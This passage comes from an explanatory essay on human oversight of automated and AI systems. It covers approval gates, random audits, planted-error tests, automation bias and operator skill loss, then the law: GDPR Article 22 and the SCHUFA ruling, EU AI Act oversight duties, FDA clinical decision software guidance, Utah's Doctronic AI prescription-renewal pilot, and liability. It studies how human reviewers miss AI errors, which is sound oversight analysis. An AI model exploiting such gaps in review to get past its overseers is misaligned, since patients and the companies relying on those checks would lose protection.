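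The calculation suggests requiring approval only for actions that could be very harmful or hard to undo. If 40 of the 400 requests are of this kind, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each. As with spending caps, the company has to consider the total harm as well as the harm from each action.

The software can also escalate cases when its confidence is low. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that medical AI abstain when it gets inputs it wasn't designed for, and that clinicians have a way to get expert review. Escalation helps only with errors where the model's confidence is low. If it has low confidence in five of the day's eight wrong requests and high confidence in the other three, those three go through without a check. The pneumonia models that rated asthma as protective might have done so with high confidence.

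Random audits can find some of the confident mistakes. A reviewer who spends a whole shift on audits, at 20 minutes each, can examine 24 of the 400 actions. If eight of the 400 are wrong each day, the sample has a 39% chance of including at least one on a given day and a 92% chance over five days. The audits give the reviewer enough time to recognise a mistake and find its cause, but they won't prevent individual errors.

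A company can test an approval gate by planting errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 30 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%, which is too low for the gate in the example. The purchasing system must block any planted order that the reviewer approves. The test also covers only mistakes that someone thought to plant. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company could avoid some of that loss of trust by telling reviewers that the test errors exist and removing the test errors from the model's record afterwards. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with a fictitious medical task and concludes that such warnings can reduce the influence of a biased AI.

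As a remedy for lost skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't feasible. If manual control uses 10% more energy, half an hour of it in an eight-hour shift raises energy use by about 0.6%, which is worth accepting if the plant would otherwise have nobody able to run it. A simulator is the only option for rare emergencies, but it can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach people how to investigate unfamiliar problems as well as how to follow procedures. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

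Some operators find their own ways to practice manual control. Lisanne Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Displays can help if they give people something to check. For a bearing replacement, a useful screen would show the recent vibration beside the pump's normal level, the date of the last replacement, the estimated risk with and without the job, and the cost of the next-best option, such as running the pump slowly until the weekend. A fluent paragraph about why the bearing needs replacing could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Bainbridge went further, arguing that if a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if another method would work better.

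If there is time, the reviewer can decide before seeing the software's decision. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the AI led clinicians to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer. Nobody has time to decide first on 400 requests a day, but a planner could do so for the 40 that need approval.

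## What the law requires and who answers for harm

A system can satisfy all six premises and still be illegal to run. It will also make some harmful mistakes, and someone has to compensate the people it hurts. Many of the rules depend on whether software makes a decision or only informs a person who does, but lawyers and engineers don't always agree on which of these a system is doing.

### When a credit score is a decision

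A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

Her case turned on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply, and finds that SCHUFA's score met all of them:

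- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges considered it broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
- It must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

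The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The woman would have a right to an explanation but couldn't get one, because SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to explain its score, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the result.

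SCHUFA's score is an open-loop forecast, since nothing happens until a bank acts. The court nevertheless treated it as a decision because of how banks used it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling therefore rests on a factual finding about the banks. If they had treated the score as a minor factor, the result might have been different. A commentary on Mondaq notes that it is unclear what "draw strongly" on a score means in practice.

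### Recommendations that staff always follow

The ruling helps us think about recommendations that staff almost always follow, but it doesn't settle the matter. Suppose hospital software recommends which patients should get a place at a specialist clinic, and staff follow its recommendations 98 times in 100. The recommendations clearly matter to patients, and staff seem to draw strongly on them.

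But the hospital both runs the software and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. It could reopen if the software's vendor kept the method secret. A court might focus instead on whether the staff actually review anything. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision with only token human involvement still falls under Article 22, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it.

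A 98% acceptance rate can't show whether the review is real, because careful staff would also accept nearly every recommendation from excellent software. Better evidence would be whether reviewers see anything the software doesn't, and how many planted errors they catch. If Article 22 did apply, decisions based on health data would also need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

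Article 22 protects people, so it doesn't cover an order for a pump bearing, however automatic the order is.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
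- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a closed-loop system can be lawful. Its human oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. For example, stopping an insulin pump safely can't simply mean cutting off the insulin. Article 14's main weakness is that people may miss an error even when they have every means of noticing it.

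Not every closed loop is high-risk:

| System | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Insulin pump with a learned controller | High-risk, because EU law requires an outside body to assess closed-loop medical devices of this kind |
| AI that keeps pressure safe in a public water network | High-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| AI that controls a factory machine | Depends on its safety role and on special rules for machinery |
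| AI that orders spare bearings | Probably not high-risk |
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | Probably not an AI system at all |

As the last row shows, the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so these duties may not apply to a simple fixed controller, even though they apply to a learned controller doing the same job. MCAS also followed a fixed rule. Fixed-rule systems still have to meet other product safety laws, and aircraft have their own. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

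The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These systems include AI for credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

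Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). An old controller could therefore run for years without meeting Article 14.

### When the FDA regulates medical software

In the United States, Congress exempted some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains how it interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

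1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, or patterns such as the stream of readings from a glucose sensor.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single lab result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

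A program that lists approved asthma drugs for a doctor can meet all four criteria, but an insulin controller can't, because it analyses sensor readings and acts without a doctor. An app that forecasts glucose from the same stream of readings also fails the first criterion, even if it never recommends a dose.

How the FDA treats a program also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history and certain test results to forecast future cardiovascular events. It does intend to regulate the same program if the forecast covers the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't check the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse.

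Whether software is regulated as a medical device therefore doesn't depend on whether it forecasts or prescribes. A sepsis alert that recommends nothing can be a regulated device because it is urgent, while software that drafts a treatment plan for a slow disease may be exempt. This is sensible if doctors check the less urgent recommendations. But the exemption depends on whether the software enables doctors to check, and nobody has to show that they do.

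The January revision also relaxed the rules on software that offers a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency published the 6 January version without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The guidance interprets a binding statute but isn't legally binding itself.

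### Approving changes in advance

A learned controller may improve with retraining, but a new FDA review for every update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and the risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

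For example, the maker of an insulin pump might plan to retrain its glucose forecast every year and release each new version only if it passes fixed tests. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety, such as doubling the maximum dose, would normally need a new review.

The tests should measure patient outcomes as well as forecast accuracy, because a retrained model can forecast more accurately while its use still harms patients, as in the cancer centre example.

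### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing how far a state can let AI prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies with promising AI products. In January 2026, the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions.

According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new treatment. The list excludes controlled drugs, injections and drugs that need routine lab tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

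The programme has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts this phase at 250 patients. In the second, doctors review decisions afterwards. Healthesystems reads the contract as requiring this for all of the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample. The third phase relies on random checks. Doctronic thus moves from an approval gate to an audit, and then to automatic interventions by the AI.

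Seven months in, Fierce Healthcare reported that the programme was still in its first phase. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
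|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved the renewal | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed with its caution | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it too cautious | 87 |

The results are encouraging, but they come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors. The 97% figure is also generous because only cases in which the first doctor hesitated got a second opinion, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The state has begun an independent review.

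Agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients do better, either. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. Even if 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1 in 80. Doctors were also checking every renewal, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the AI is without them.

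Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals after seeing how often the system was too cautious. That would lower the system's threshold for acting, so the agreement rates from the stricter setting would no longer apply.

### Objections to the Utah programme

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after launch. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that a patient who comes in for a renewal may, for example, mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to decide whether the drug caused it.

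In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) relied on a doctor's review of every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones.

The AI office makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary renewals. It notes in its memorandum that busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue some refills from dispensing records alone. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because patients don't take their medication as prescribed, though easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. But the office concedes that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which the programme treats. A trial that randomly assigned patients to AI or ordinary renewals could test whether those with AI renewals take their drugs more reliably and come to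 less harm.

The office has responded to some of the criticism by proposing to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill. It also recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records. According to Fierce Healthcare, the office and the medical board now have a joint working group.

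It is less clear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. Its executives wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had asked for it, and they regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But under the FDA's guidance, software that gives treatment recommendations to patients is a device, which suggests that a chatbot renewing their prescriptions could be one too, and Utah can't waive federal law.

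The agreement may also need renewing soon. It lasts 12 months from signing, and Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* gives the signing date as October 2025.

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further than Utah. It would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it. ABC News reported in July 2026 that state and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed state licences for AI medical services.

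### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose an automatic hospital pump gives a patient too much of a blood pressure drug. One company developed the control software, a second integrated it with a sensor and a pump, the hospital operates the device, and a nurse supervises it. Who has to pay depends on the country and on what went wrong, but the usual pattern is:

| Cause of the overdose | Who is most likely to be liable |
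|---|---|
| The software miscalculates the dose | The developer, and the company that sells the finished device |
| The sensor is one that nobody tested with this controller | The integrator |
| The hospital ignored a recall, or used the device on unsuitable patients | The hospital |
| The nurse silenced an alarm without looking at the patient | The hospital as employer, and possibly the nurse |

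Several causes can combine to harm a patient, who will rarely know which one was responsible. A patient who has to prove that a particular company was careless may need technical records that only the company holds.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims over products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one seems likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

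The directive covers systems that change after sale. A manufacturer can remain liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a safety update. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. An integrator that retrains a controller could fall under this rule.

The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their private property and data, but not damage to property used only for business. A factory therefore can't use it to recover the cost of a seized pump, and a business like PocketOS couldn't use it to claim for lost customer records. Claims against a careless hospital still depend on national law because the Commission has dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

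Businesses mostly divide such losses by contract. In the earlier example, faulty software ordered $320,000 of bearings over a weekend. If the vendor's contract limits its liability to the annual fee of $20,000, the factory bears up to $300,000. A buyer should check that limit before giving software permission to spend money.

Companies also try to limit their liability to consumers. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the programme. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves patients' right to sue, makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring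 the system, and requires it to cover claims against the office.

### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The person protects the company, much as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber should have expected such a lapse, because it had put one person in a car that nearly always drove itself and, according to US accident investigators, supervised its drivers poorly. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during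 automated driving.

In a more recent case, decided in August 2025, a federal jury held both the driver and Tesla responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman and badly injuring a man. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a driver's obvious mistake doesn't necessarily clear the manufacturer.

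Some doctors in Utah may have even less control. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the medical board worried about liability, and that the head of the AI office said physicians couldn't opt out because the choice belonged to patients. A chatbot could renew a doctor's prescription without the doctor's knowledge, and it would be unfair to hold the doctor responsible for that renewal.

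EU law gives some protection. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured patient by pointing to a nurse's mistake, although it may later try to recover part of the money from the hospital. A hospital that gives one nurse too many automatic pumps to supervise may be breaching its own duties under the AI Act. Neither law prevents the nurse from being sacked, disciplined or prosecuted.

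Supervisors should answer for ignoring errors that are easy to catch. Their responsibility should depend on what a competent person could have done with the same information, time and authority. Planting errors among the requests they review can help to establish this. If reviewers catch only 30% of wrong requests in a company's own tests, the company has little excuse for blaming a reviewer who misses one.
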